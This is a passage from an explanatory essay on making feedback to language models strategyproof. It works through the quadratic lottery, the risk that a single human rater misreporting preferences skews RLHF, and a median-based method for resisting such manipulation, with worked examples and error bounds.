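The best rules found so far fall well short of 94%. With three options and many raters, choosing a random rater's favourite guarantees only about half of the best total. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen show that the best strategyproof rule that uses only rankings guarantees between 61.6% and 64.1%. A rule that also uses scores can guarantee more than 66.0%.

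The guarantees for rankings get much worse as the number of options grows. With 1,000 options, no strategyproof rule that uses only rankings can guarantee more than 5%. These are worst cases, but Wojtowicz and colleagues found much smaller losses from a random dictatorship in data from real people.

### A lottery that makes honest scores pay

The rule that guarantees more than 66% relies on the quadratic lottery, which Feige and Tennenholtz devised. The developer picks one rater at random and rescales their scores so that their first choice gets 1 and their last choice 0. If the second choice then has a score of s, the lottery selects

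- the first choice with probability (4 − s²) / 6
- the second choice with probability (1 + 2s) / 6
- the last choice with probability (1 − s)² / 6

The rater who values A, B and C at 10, 6 and 0 does best by reporting a 6 for B:

| Score reported for B | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of C | Rater's average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 7.67 |
| 6 | 60.7% | 36.7% | 2.7% | 8.27 |
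| 10 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0.0% | 8.00 |

Raising B's score makes B more likely to win by taking probability from A and C, in proportions that depend on the score. Suppose the rater values A at 10, B at 6 and C at 0. At a reported score of 4, a small increase takes 40% of B's extra probability from A and 60% from C. For each unit of probability moved to B, the rater loses 0.4 × 10 = 4 on average and gains 6, so the rater does better by raising the score. At a reported score of 8, the loss is 8 and the gain is still 6, so the rater does better by lowering it. The loss and gain are equal at exactly 6, the rater's real value for B.

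Cardinal feedback can therefore be strategyproof, but only if the lottery sometimes selects an answer the rater likes less. Even if every rater values answers A, B and C at 10, 6 and 0, the lottery chooses B more than a third of the time and C 2.7% of the time. The lottery alone guarantees 61.8% of the highest possible total value. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen get above 66% by using it 71% of the time and choosing a random rater's favourite otherwise. If all raters hold the values above, this mixture gives them an average of 8.77, while honest score voting would give them 10.

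Randomness is less of an obstacle for a language model than for an election, since the model already samples its answers at random. But a developer would have to remove dangerous answers first, because the lottery gives even a rater's last choice some chance of winning. Because of the rescaling, the lottery measures how a rater's second choice compares with their first and last, but not whether one rater cares more than another.

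### How one rater can ruin the result

Several researchers have looked for rules that would make RLHF itself resist misreporting. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses payments to deter groups from reporting more polarised preferences than they have. *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Hao and Duan, 2024) adjusts each rater's weight over time instead of using payments, so that more accurate raters count for more. This approach suits questions with a correct answer better than questions of taste or values, where an honest rater may disagree with everyone else.

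*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies raters who legitimately want different things and care about how the trained model behaves. It assumes that each rater's reward for an answer is a weighted sum of the answer's features. Raters compare pairs of answers and can misreport by choosing as if they had different weights.

They show that a single rater can ruin the result under Pessimistic Social Welfare, an existing method that fits a separate reward function to each rater and adds them up. A simplified version of their example has eleven raters and two answers:

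| Feature | Rater 1's real weight | Weight for each of the other ten | Amount in answer A | Amount in answer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Mentions of rater 1's hobby | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Semicolons | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Answer A has a total utility of 10 and B has 0.01, so A wins if everyone is honest. Rater 1 slightly prefers B, but exaggerating their love of the hobby would barely help, because B hardly mentions it. Instead, rater 1 falsely reports a weight of 11 on semicolons. B's reported total becomes 11, so it beats A. Rater 1 gains 0.01, while the group's true total utility falls from 10 to 0.01.

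Rater 1 exaggerates their weight to 11 by choosing the answer with more semicolons practically every time. This works because the other raters' preferences are mild compared with the largest weight the method allows. If the developer capped every weight at 1, rater 1 could add only 1 to B's total, against A's 10.

### The k-fold loss

Avoiding this problem completely can also make results much worse. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters, any strategyproof method can deliver as little as 1/k of the best achievable average utility, and that more data doesn't help. The proof turns an election into an RLHF problem and applies the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which shows that the only strategyproof voting rules are dictatorships and votes between two fixed options.

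Suppose ten raters all value answer B at about 1, but one of them, the dictator, values A very slightly more, while the other nine value A at practically 0. A dictatorship chooses A, for a total utility of about 1, although B would have provided about 10. Choosing the dictator at random doesn't help if each rater has a different favourite, worth almost nothing to the others, and they all value the same second choice almost as highly as their favourite. Whoever is chosen picks their own favourite, worth about 1 in total, over the shared second choice, worth about 10.

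The paper's argument for rules that use chance leaves a gap because it covers only mixtures of dictatorships and votes between two fixed options. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen mention another strategyproof rule, which chooses at random between one rater's top two answers. In the example with private favourites, this rule would pick the shared answer half the time. But if each rater had two private favourites and ranked the shared answer a close third, it would also achieve only a tenth of the best total.

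### Taking a median for each feature

To avoid the k-fold loss, Kleine Buening and colleagues add an assumption about what training can do. It must be able to raise or lower the average amount of each feature in the model's answers without affecting the others. Their method, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, has four steps:

1. Fit a separate set of feature weights to each rater's comparisons by maximum likelihood (the "MLE" in the name).
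2. Work out a range of weights for each rater that is consistent with their comparisons.
3. For each feature, take the median weight across raters, and do this for every combination of weights within those ranges.
4. Score each possible model by the worst of these medians, and choose the model with the highest score.

In the semicolon example, the reported weights for semicolons are one 11 and ten 0s, so the median is 0. The median for accuracy is 1, so A wins and rater 1's false claim has no effect.

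If the developer knew each rater's reported weights exactly, the method would be fully strategyproof under this assumption. Training would push each feature as high as possible if its median weight were positive and as low as possible if it were negative. Since only the median's sign would matter, each feature would in effect get its own majority vote between more and less. A rater who wants more of a feature could never gain by asking for less, and exaggerating how much they want it wouldn't change the median's sign.

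Real features are harder to separate. If adding legal detail also makes answers longer, raters who want detail but dislike length have to trade one against the other. How much weight they give each feature then matters again, which can bring back the incentive to exaggerate.

With limited data, the method is only approximately strategyproof, because errors in the estimated weights can flip a sign. With probability at least 1 − δ, a rater's gain from misreporting is at most

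constant × κ × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

Here d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons from each rater. The factor κ is larger when the rater's comparisons give the developer little information about some of the ways the model could behave. Raters can't change κ, because it depends on the pairs they see, not their choices. Quadrupling the number of comparisons roughly halves the possible gain.

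Raters may still exaggerate, but this is harmless if they keep the right sign. A rater who wants more accuracy might overstate the weight they give it, so that estimation errors are less likely to make that weight look negative. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that such exaggeration can't weaken their guarantee for the group.

That guarantee limits how far the trained model's average utility can fall below the best achievable:

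loss ≤ constant × √(d log(k/δ) / k) + constant × k × κ* × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

The factor κ* is like κ, but measures only how well the comparisons cover the best model's behaviour. The first term comes from using medians instead of means and shrinks as the number of raters grows. The second comes from estimation error and grows with the number of raters. If a developer doubles the number of raters, each rater has to make about four times as many comparisons to keep the second term from growing, even if they all have the same preferences. Similar bounds hold for tasks with several steps. The results are mathematical, and the researchers did not test the method on a language model.

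The first term also needs a stronger condition than the paper states. The proof assumes that raters' weights are drawn independently from a distribution without heavy tails, and concludes that the median approaches the mean as raters are added. That holds for symmetric distributions but not lopsided ones. Suppose 20% of raters give a feature a weight of 1 and 80% give it −0.1, the same utility gaps as in the example of 100 users. The mean is 0.12 and the median is −0.1, however many raters take part. The method would push the feature as low as possible, although raising it would increase average utility.
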